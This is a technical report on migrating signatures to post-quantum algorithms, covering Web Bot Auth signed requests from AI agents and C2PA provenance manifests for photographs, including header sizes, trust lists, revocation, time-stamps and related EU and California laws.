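### One signed request, field by field

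Before booking, the assistant requests prices from the hotel's website. The draft *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) specifies three extra headers for this request. The second, Signature-Input, contains several fields.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | https://assistant.example | Where the operator publishes its keys |
| Signature-Input: covered parts | the hotel's host name and the Signature-Agent field | What the signature protects |
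| Signature-Input: created, expires | 10:00 and 10:01 | When the signature is valid |
| Signature-Input: keyid | a hash of the public key | Which published key to use |
| Signature-Input: tag | web-bot-auth | Which protocol the signature is for |
| Signature | 88 characters with Ed25519 | The signature itself |

The website checks the request as follows:

1. It looks for a stored copy of the keys published at the operator's address. If it has none, it fetches them over HTTPS from a fixed path there.
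2. It selects the key that matches the keyid. It must look up the address and the key together, because otherwise an attacker could sign with their own key and claim someone else's address.
3. It rebuilds the signed text from the covered parts, then checks the signature, the times and the tag.
4. It decides what to do with the request under its own policy.

A signature that covers only the host name is valid for any request to that site until it expires. Someone who obtained the signature above could reuse it within the minute to submit a booking form. Meunier and Major therefore recommend also signing the request's method (read or submit) and path. Protecting the contents of a form requires a separate hash.

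A valid signature proves only that someone holding a key from that address signed those parts of the request. The operator could be dishonest, or could abandon the address at any time and set up another.

### Privacy and gatekeepers

EFF (2026) objects that websites could use Web Bot Auth to block competitors, dissidents and anyone who hasn't paid, as well as abusive bots. Researchers, archivists and startups that can't afford to pay would lose access.

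An operator can use the protocol without anyone's approval and needs only a key and a web address. Meunier and Major stress that a missing signature is no evidence against the sender. The risk comes mainly from lists of approved agents. To join Cloudflare's list of "signed agents", an operator must apply to the company and comply with its policy (Cloudflare's *The age of agents*). Tech Policy Press reports that roughly 20% of all websites use Cloudflare, so its list could matter more than the protocol. Cloudflare has also proposed registries that anyone could publish, which would help if websites chose to use other people's lists.

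A migration would make exclusion more likely. Small operators often lack the staff to change algorithms quickly, and a website that refuses old signatures will block those that haven't switched as well as forgers.

Websites also have trouble with shared agents. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) explains that the server sees the intermediary but not the user behind it. If one customer of an assistant misbehaves, the website may have to block all of them. Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) reports that a "Hashed User ID" now lets sites act on a single account. Such an ID should differ from site to site so that websites can't use it to combine their records of the same person.

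*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes hiding the operator too. An outside organisation, the "anchor", vets operators and gives them credentials. The website learns that an agent holds a credential from that anchor, but not which agent it is. The website can still limit how many requests each agent makes, but it can't block a particular operator or audit that operator's activity. This system would probably be harder to migrate. The agent proves that it holds a valid signature without showing it, so changing the signature algorithm would mean changing the proof as well.

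None of these schemes covers an agent that doesn't declare itself. In *Know Your Agent*, Loosemore (2026) notes that an agent working in the customer's own browser may look exactly like the customer. He recommends safeguards on the action itself, such as a spending cap, a new confirmation for anything unusual, and a way to undo the action. Those safeguards would still work if someone broke the signature algorithm.

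### Which parts are slow to replace

The times in the last three rows are judgements.

| Part | Who must act | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Access token | the login server | minutes or hours |
| Request signature | the operator | 24 hours at most, if it follows the draft's advice |
| Operator's key, same algorithm | the operator | about a day, if websites refresh their copies daily |
| Keys copied into other people's lists | each list's maintainer | weeks or longer |
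| Identifiers and libraries for a new algorithm | standards writers and programmers | about a year |
| Verifiers | a few large companies, plus every independent server | one to three years |

Web Bot Auth has an advantage over most of the schemes in earlier sections because each operator controls which keys count as its own. Suppose the assistant's operator publishes an ML-DSA key and removes its Ed25519 key. Once websites refresh their copies of the operator's keys, a forged Ed25519 signature in its name fails, even if every other operator still uses Ed25519. The operator doesn't have to wait for websites to stop accepting Ed25519 altogether, but they do have to support ML-DSA.

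This protection depends on web certificates, because the website fetches the keys over an HTTPS connection. An attacker who could forge a certificate authority's signature and intercept that connection could substitute their own key. An operator that adopts ML-DSA is therefore still exposed to this attack until web certificates migrate too.

Another weakness is that the draft has no way to revoke a stolen key. Instead, the operator removes the key, and each website stops accepting it at its next refresh. If the refresh fails, the website must keep its stored copy so that an outage doesn't disable every agent. A thief who can block the refresh can therefore keep using the key.

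A rough estimate for Web Bot Auth is one year for identifiers and libraries, one for the large verifiers, six months for the signers and a year and a half of delay. That makes four years, ending in December 2030. If independent servers need three years instead of one, the total is six years. The shutdown should be easier than in most schemes because every signed request includes its operator's address, so verifiers know whom to contact.

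Payment mandates need longer protection than other agent signatures. In *Post-Quantum Signature Profile for AP2-style Agent-Payment Mandates*, Chau and Au Yeung (2026) note that financial rules in Hong Kong and the EU require companies to keep payment records for five to seven years. A mandate signed this month may have to serve as evidence in 2033. They propose adding an ML-DSA-65 signature beside the present P-256 one; their company sells post-quantum products. Existing verifiers would ignore the added signature, so it would help only where verifiers are set to require it. Time-stamping the stored mandates, as archives do, would preserve the evidence without waiting for the payment networks.

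### What ML-DSA-44 costs in a request header

HTTP headers carry signatures as text, which takes four characters for every three bytes, rounded up. An Ed25519 signature has 64 bytes and an ML-DSA-44 signature 2,420, so they take

4 × 22 = 88 characters and 4 × 807 = 3,228 characters

The table compares them with the 8,190-character default limit for one header in Apache, a common web server. A request can have two signatures in the same header, for example when an agent uses a remote browser and both sign the request.

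| Signatures in the header | Characters | Data per billion requests | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Ed25519 | 88 | 88 gigabytes | 1% |
| One ML-DSA-44 | 3,228 | 3.2 terabytes | 39% |
| Two ML-DSA-44 | 6,456 | 6.5 terabytes | 79% |
| Two ML-DSA-65 | 8,824 | 8.8 terabytes | 108% |

Switching from Ed25519 to ML-DSA-44 adds 3,140 characters to each request, or 3.1 terabytes per billion requests. For a company that handles a billion signed requests a day, that averages about 290 megabits a second, which a large network can easily carry. Checking the signatures also takes little computing power. Chau and Au Yeung estimate 0.3 milliseconds per check for the larger ML-DSA-65, so a billion checks would take about 83 hours on one processor core.

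The header limit is a bigger constraint. One ML-DSA-44 signature fits easily and two barely fit, so adding a third signer to the chain, or using a higher security level for two signatures, would cause failures. Server owners can raise the limit, but an agent can't know which owners have done so.

Agents can avoid sending a large signature with every request. The website could check one signature and then issue a temporary session token. Over 100 requests, the ML-DSA-44 signature would add an average of 32 characters per request, plus the token. The agent could also repeat the same signature on one connection, where header compression would shrink the repeats to almost nothing. Meunier and Major advise against reusing signatures because anyone who sees one can use it until it expires. Larger signatures will make reuse more tempting, so verifiers should limit how long they accept each signature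 before agents switch to ML-DSA.

### Migrating the most important keys first

The preprint *Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) divides the work into seven areas and separates agents' everyday credentials from their trust anchors. Its rule is to "migrate anchors first", because a forged anchor endangers every agent that depends on it. Most of the work is replacing credentials, since a company may have a great many of them but only a few anchors.

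The rule makes sense, but it needs two changes for agents. Updating verifiers must come before replacing anchors, because a new anchor can't work until verifiers support its algorithm. The preprint also assumes that everyday credentials are shared secrets, which quantum computers hardly threaten. Web Bot Auth forbids shared secrets and gives each operator a public key, which an attacker with a quantum computer could break directly. Its anchors are the web's certificate authorities, and operators don't control when those authorities migrate.

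The preprint also argues that companies create more migration work as they deploy more agents. Suppose a company has 1,000 agents on old algorithms and migrates 300 a year, while its departments add 400 new ones that also use old algorithms. After a year, it has 1,100 to migrate. Rules for buying and building new agents may therefore achieve more than a larger migration team.

### Committing to the next key in advance

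An operator can prepare for a sudden break by committing to its next key before anyone needs it. Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI), a system for managing digital identities, does this as follows:

1. The operator creates a current key and a next key. It publishes the current public key, but only a hash of the next one.
2. It signs everyday messages with the current key.
3. To change keys, it reveals the next public key, signs the change with the matching private key, and publishes a hash of the key after that.
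4. Verifiers hash the revealed key and check that the result matches the earlier hash.

An attacker who breaks the current key can forge messages but can't take over the identity, because deriving the next private key requires the next public key, which no outsider has seen. The operator can therefore recover after the break, while most systems have to migrate before it. Hardman makes this case in a white paper promoting KERI and notes that the next key can use a post-quantum algorithm.

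The next key should use a different algorithm. If it relied on the same broken one, a fast attacker could derive the private key as soon as the operator revealed the public key, then publish a competing key change. The operator also has to notice the forgeries, which keep working until verifiers learn of the new key. Hardman reports that adding a post-quantum algorithm to KERI's Python software took a couple of hours, but that was a trial in one program. Updating the verifiers that other people run would take much longer.

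Web Bot Auth has no field for committing to a spare key in advance, but adding one would be useful. Operators could publish the 32-byte hash of a spare ML-DSA key now. A website that had stored the hash could later reject an attacker's substitute key, even if the attacker had forged the web certificate.

### Settling the algorithm rules early

Many organisations are writing standards for agents. In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, Flanagan (2026) lists eight, plus various industry groups. She finds less direct duplication than one might expect. Some of the work is converging. The IETF draft for agent descriptions now takes its fields from OAuth's list, and both Web Bot Auth and WIMSE rely on HTTP Message Signatures.

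Key delivery is more fragmented. Web Bot Auth defines three ways to find an operator's key, and a separate February proposal to the IETF's HTTP group (Pauly, 2026) defines four. Moving to ML-DSA means updating and testing the code for each method a verifier supports.

The main gap is in IANA's list of algorithms for signed requests, *HTTP Message Signature* (2023). The list, last updated in July 2026, contains six algorithms, none of them post-quantum. OAuth tokens can already use the ML-DSA identifiers that *ML-DSA for JOSE and COSE* (Prorock and Steele, 2026) defined in May. The hotel could therefore receive a post-quantum access token in a request that the agent can sign only with an older algorithm. Adding ML-DSA to the list requires a published specification and an expert's approval. One addition could serve both Web Bot Auth and WIMSE, although Web Bot Auth also has to define the keyid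 for ML-DSA keys.

Verifiers may accept fewer algorithms than the list includes. According to *web-bot-auth*, Cloudflare's verifier accepts only Ed25519, which uses one of the 256-bit curves under suspicion since this month's disclosures. The list already includes P-384 and RSA, but an operator can't switch to either if the main verifier doesn't accept it.

The Web Bot Auth group could require every verifier to support P-384 now and ML-DSA-44 once it is on the list. Verifiers should take the algorithm from the operator's published key, never from the request, which would avoid the "none" flaw in JSON Web Tokens. The group could also publish test requests with long signatures and set a date to review Ed25519.

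Any such rule should require more than a new signature, since the fake Biden calls also had valid signatures. An agent platform could sign every customer's requests with one key, which would satisfy a website's rule but reveal little about the sender. Amazon and Cloudflare have been working to let AgentCore's customers sign for themselves. An operator could also meet a migration deadline by publishing an ML-DSA key but leave its Ed25519 key beside it, which would give no protection against forgery. Verifiers can detect this by checking whether the old key is still at the operator's address.

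Signers have better reasons than verifiers to wait before adopting ML-DSA. The draft may change, ML-DSA makes requests longer, and further work on lattices might favour another algorithm. But a verifier can add support with some code and testing, and agents can keep sending short signatures until they need the longer ones. Adding support will also never be easier than it is now, while a few companies do most of the checking.

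## Applying the steps to media files

Media files are harder to migrate than models or agents because someone may want to check a photograph decades after its camera stopped working. Cameras often keep their keys in hardware, and people copy, crop and recompress the signed files without the signer's knowledge.

### What a manifest contains

C2PA calls its signed record a manifest. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, version 2.3 of the technical specification, describes how a camera makes one:

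1. The camera writes assertions, which are statements about the picture, such as which device took it and when.
2. One assertion contains a hash of the file's bytes, which ties the manifest to this picture. The hash can skip some ranges of bytes, including the space for the manifest itself.
3. The camera writes a claim, which lists a hash of each assertion, and signs it.
4. It adds its certificate and those of the certificate authorities (CAs) above it, except for the trust anchor.
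5. If it is online, it can also get a trusted time-stamp on the signature, and a signed statement from the CA that nobody has revoked the certificate.

Suppose the photographer then crops the picture. The editing program hashes the new version, signs a second manifest, and keeps the camera's manifest as an "ingredient". A viewer can check the second hash but not the first, because the original pixels are gone. The program therefore checks the camera's manifest when it opens the picture and records the result, as C2PA explains. Anyone who relies on the earlier history is also relying on the editing program to have checked and recorded it correctly.

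### Well-formed, valid and trusted

A verifier can give three results, each including the one before it. The requirements come from C2PA, and the last column is inferred from them.

| Result | Main requirement | What a forger needs |
|---|---|---|
| Well-formed | The manifest follows the format's rules | A program that writes the format |
| Valid | The signature is correct, the certificate was in date, and no check found it revoked | A certificate of the right type, even from the forger's own CA |
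| Trusted | The certificate leads to an anchor on the verifier's trust list | A trusted signer's key, or a trusted device that can be tricked |

A "valid" result does not guarantee that the signer's certificate has not been revoked, because a verifier may skip the online revocation check. C2PA made the check optional because the query can reveal which file someone is viewing. It also forbids signers from using the certificate authority's full revocation list, mainly because such lists can be large.

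*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) argues that C2PA should require verifiers to check whether a certificate has been revoked, using full revocation lists. Full lists protect privacy better because a verifier can download a whole list without revealing which certificate it is checking. In the paper's tests, one approved verifier still accepted an image signed under Nikon's revoked certificate. Another rejected the image, but neither reported that the certificate had been revoked.

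### How C2PA can change its algorithms

Version 2.3, from December 2025, allows ECDSA with three curves (P-256, P-384 and P-521), RSA with keys of at least 2,048 bits, and Ed25519. None of these algorithms is post-quantum. Golaszewski and colleagues report that version 2.4 followed in April 2026, so a planner should check the latest list of allowed algorithms.

The specification has a list of allowed algorithms and a list of deprecated ones, which is still empty. Signers must stop using a deprecated algorithm, but verifiers must still accept it. Verifiers must reject any algorithm on neither list. This is the short registry that suits signed files.

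The lists contain no dates, so verifiers would keep accepting new forgeries made with a deprecated algorithm. Users may not get a warning either. The specification requires the status code "algorithm.deprecated" for old hash functions, but doesn't require it for old signature algorithms. C2PA could fix both problems now without affecting any existing file.

C2PA is still waiting for software libraries to support ML-DSA, although one supplier, wolfSSL, advertises that its *wolfCOSE* already supports ML-DSA signatures in COSE, C2PA's signature format. Verifiers can follow a new specification quickly. The Content Authenticity Initiative, which publishes open-source C2PA tools, updated its code for version 2.2 of the specification by 17 June 2025, about a month after its release. But each company that builds the code into a product has to ship its own update.

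### Whether a manifest can last "indefinitely"

According to the specification, verifiers can check time-stamped manifests "indefinitely". This is true if the only problem is an expired certificate.

Anyone who can forge P-256 signatures can sign a fake picture in a camera's name, and can backdate it if any trusted time-stamping service also used P-256. Verifiers will trust the fake as long as C2PA lets them accept P-256. If C2PA removes P-256, they will reject the fake along with every genuine photograph signed with P-256.

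C2PA can set an end date for a camera CA's trust anchor, so that verifiers accept only signatures time-stamped before that date. Verifiers would still accept the older photographs if their time-stamps were still reliable. But the specification doesn't provide end dates for the trust anchors of time-stamping services.

Renewing the time-stamps doesn't solve the problem under version 2.3 of the C2PA specification. A new time-stamp covers the camera's signature but not the old time-stamp, so it can't preserve the original date. A verifier that has to rely on the new time-stamp must reject the picture if the camera's certificate expired before the new date. It would also ignore a post-quantum time-stamp, because the algorithm isn't on the list of allowed algorithms. An archive can keep renewed evidence separately, but ordinary C2PA verifiers won't use it.

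Adding a second manifest is more promising. Before P-256 is broken, a photo agency's software could check the camera's manifest, keep it as an ingredient, and sign and time-stamp a new manifest with ML-DSA. C2PA already has "update manifests" for changes that don't alter the pixels. A later verifier could check the agency's signature and confirm that the hash of the camera's manifest still matches, without relying on P-256. The specification permits this if the verifier trusts the agency's earlier check. C2PA would only need to add ML-DSA to its list of allowed algorithms.

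### The change of trust list

C2PA has already attempted one small migration, from an interim trust list to an official one. Version 2.0 of the specification defined the official list in January 2024, but C2PA kept the list internal until it had a programme for approving products (C2PA, 2025). That programme had a soft launch in June 2025, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*. The interim list accepted new certificates until it was frozen on 1 January 2026.

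Signers had to do most of the work. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, a company must sign a legal agreement, describe how its product creates and protects keys, and get a certificate from an approved CA. The certificate records one of two security levels. Verifiers needed the new list but no new cryptography. The new certificates state a purpose that older verifiers don't recognise, so the specification suggests including one of the old purposes as well.

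C2PA promised that files signed while an interim certificate was valid would always count as valid under the old trust model, but that helps only if the verifier still has the interim list. The certificate seller DigiCert (2026) warned in August that future verifiers might not trust such files. In early 2026, C2PA's Verify site was still using the interim list, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*.

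Files without a time-stamp have a more immediate problem, because they fail validation when the certificate expires. Golaszewski and colleagues found that an image from an Arizona election office's pilot passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

C2PA set a date for freezing the interim list but no date for refusing signatures made under it. It hoped to encourage upgrades "without strict mandates". The migration is therefore still unfinished almost three years after C2PA defined the official list.

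### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

In February 2026 C2PA announced that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of its standard. In another version of the announcement, C2PA referred only to "thousands" of organisations that implement and contribute to the standard, so the 6,000 figure isn't a reliable count of products. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July.

Italics in the next two tables mark commonly cited figures and dates that a planner should check against the original reports and laws.

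| Product or test | Finding |
|---|---|
| Leica M11-P | *first camera to sign its pictures, October 2023* |
| Google Pixel 10 | *signs pictures from its camera app by default, since September 2025* |
| Samsung Galaxy S25 | *signs pictures edited with its AI tools, since early 2025* |
| OpenAI's image generator | *has signed its pictures since February 2024* |
| Washington Post test (October 2025) | *one of eight platforms gave any sign that an uploaded video was AI-made* |
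| Indicator audit (2025) | *platforms labelled about 30% of 516 AI-made posts* |

Signing has spread faster than checking. The Pixel 10 was also the first device to reach C2PA's higher security level, but the two tests suggest that most viewers never saw the information. The strength of the signing algorithm doesn't matter if a platform deletes the manifest.

### What the EU and California require

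New laws may push platforms to check more files.

| Law | Who must act | Duty | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI generators | Mark output so that software can detect it as AI-made | *2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market* |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Professional users of AI | Disclose deepfakes, with some exceptions | *2 August 2026* |
| California, SB 942 | Generators with over a million monthly users | Put a hidden mark in pictures, video and audio, offer a visible one, and provide a free detection tool | *2 August 2026* |
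| California, AB 853 | Platforms with over two million monthly users | Look for provenance data, show it, and not knowingly remove it | *1 January 2027* |
| California, AB 853 | Makers of cameras and phones | Offer owners a hidden mark in new models | *1 January 2028* |

Amendments made in 2026 set the later EU date for existing systems. Neither the EU nor California specifies a signature algorithm, so a company could comply using P-256 signatures.

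California's rule for platforms matters most for a migration because it makes some of the largest platforms verifiers, and it takes effect in less than four weeks. If those platforms build software that handles only today's algorithms, C2PA will have to persuade them to change it later. Giving them ML-DSA test files now would take less work.

### A camera bought in 2025

Suppose a photographer bought a camera in 2025 and expects to use it until 2035. The camera's security chip holds a P-256 key and supports nothing stronger. The camera signs without a cloud service, as in DigiCert's *Issue C2PA claim signing certificates*, and renews its certificate online every year.

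| Part | Can it change after the sale? |
|---|---|
| Certificate | Yes, while the maker runs the renewal service |
| Key with the same algorithm | Yes, if the chip can generate a new one |
| Signature algorithm | Only in ordinary software, outside the chip |
| Manifest format | Yes, through a firmware update |
| Key that checks firmware updates | Usually not |
| Pictures already taken | The owner can add a new manifest but can't redo the old signature |

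If a migration began this month and took nine and a half years, the middle estimate, it would end in mid-2036, after the camera is retired. The maker should therefore plan for the camera to keep its old chip.

A firmware update could add ML-DSA in software, but malware could steal that key more easily than one in the chip. Combining it with the chip's P-256 key in a hybrid signature would be safer, because a forger would have to steal the software key and also either break P-256 or get into the chip. The C2PA specification allows only one signature per claim, so it would need to permit a composite algorithm.

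If the camera maker does nothing, the photographer's laptop can add an ML-DSA manifest to each picture on import. This protects pictures imported before P-256 fails. For pictures imported later, the manifest shows only that the laptop received the file on a certain date, because the camera's signature may be forged.

Storage isn't an obstacle. Suppose the camera and the time-stamping service each use ML-DSA-65 with two certificates in the file. Each then needs three signatures and two public keys:

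2 × (3 × 3,309 + 2 × 1,952) = 27,662 bytes

That is about 0.9% of a three-megabyte photograph, compared with about 0.02% (640 bytes) for P-256. Five such manifests, one from the camera and four from edits, would take up 4.6%.

The key that checks firmware is a more serious limit. If it also uses P-256, someone who breaks the curve and gets hold of a camera could install firmware that signs any picture. Replacing the algorithm that signs pictures wouldn't prevent this, so the maker should ask C2PA to stop trusting signatures that the camera model makes after a fixed date.

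Now suppose P-256 fails in 2030 and the photographer shows some pictures to an editor in 2035. The editor's software should distinguish these cases:

| Picture | What the verifier should report |
|---|---|
| Taken in 2026, with an ML-DSA manifest and time-stamp added in 2028 | The agency confirmed the camera's signature in 2028 |
| Apparently taken in 2026, with only P-256 signatures and time-stamps | The signature may be genuine, but forgers can now make identical ones |
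| Taken in 2034 and signed by the laptop on import | The laptop received this file in 2034, and nothing confirms which camera took it |
| No manifest | Origin unknown |

The editor shouldn't see a tampering warning for the second picture, because there is no evidence that anyone tampered with it. A validator following version 2.3 would report the picture as trusted if P-256 were still on a list, and as having an unsupported algorithm if not. The editor couldn't learn what happened from either result. C2PA needs a separate result for signatures that were once acceptable but have no reliable proof of when they were made.

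### Watermarks and fingerprints

Many platforms recompress everything, and recompressing a picture changes its bytes, so the hash no longer matches even if the picture looks the same. C2PA therefore allows "soft bindings", which help software find a lost manifest in an online repository. A soft binding is either an invisible watermark in the pixels or a fingerprint, which software computes from the picture's visible features and looks up in a database.

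A watermark can hold only a little information, but it may survive a screenshot that destroys the manifest. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) recommends using the watermark to find the fuller signed record, not to repeat that record's claim.

Soft bindings would also help with a migration. An identifier in a watermark contains no signature, so it can stay the same while the repository replaces an old manifest with one signed under ML-DSA. The watermark could then link even copies stripped of their manifest to the new one. But if attackers learn to forge the watermark, nobody can change it in the copies already circulating. Fingerprints avoid this problem because they add nothing to the picture.

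Neither method proves that the recovered manifest belongs to the picture. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) warns that an attacker can craft a picture that matches someone else's soft binding, so that it is linked to the wrong history. A manifest and a watermark can also contradict each other, for example about whether AI made the picture. A verifier should show the conflict so that an investigator can look into it.

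### Stripped data, false confidence and anonymity

Anyone can delete a C2PA manifest. The C2PA specification describes this weakness and offers soft bindings as the remedy, but they work only if the signer stored the manifest in a repository and the viewer's software looks there. A forger will not store a manifest, so C2PA is more useful for supporting a genuine picture than for exposing a fake one.

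False confidence is harder to fix. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a photograph from a Pixel 10 Pro, and an approved verifier failed to detect the change and displayed the false location. The phone had left the location out of the hash so that owners could remove it for privacy. The researchers also replaced time-stamps without detection, because the signed claim doesn't refer to the time-stamp. An honest time-stamping service would issue only a later date, so a replacement can make a picture look newer but not older. That could still mislead a court about when someone had the picture.

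The researchers conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. C2PA replies that its results describe a file's history, never whether the picture is true. That answers a complaint about staged scenes, but not one about a false location that a verifier displays as part of the file's history. Version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro incorporated some of the researchers' suggestions, but version 2.4 addressed none of their concerns. Their advice seems right for evidence supported only by a C2PA signature. A newsroom that also contacts the photographer and checks the original file faces less risk.

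A signature can endanger people who need anonymity. A certificate unique to one camera links all the pictures taken with that camera, even if none of them names the owner. Police who seize the camera could then connect it to pictures of a protest. C2PA replies that its core standard doesn't require a person's identity, and that an editor can remove identifying assertions before publication. But removing assertions doesn't remove the camera's certificate, which is part of the signature.

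Manufacturers could share one certificate among many cameras, although revoking it would then affect the owners of all of them. Or they could issue a new certificate for each picture, which protects the photographer better but needs a larger issuing service. A human rights group can instead protect the photographer by publishing a copy without the camera's manifest, signed in the group's own name, and keeping the original for a court.

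C2PA says it doesn't want people to automatically trust unsigned media less. Platforms could undermine that by ranking signed pictures higher. A migration would make the disadvantage worse, because photographers who can't afford a new camera would lose their trusted status first. Showing "origin unknown" for both missing and retired signatures would at least avoid implying that these photographers forged their pictures.
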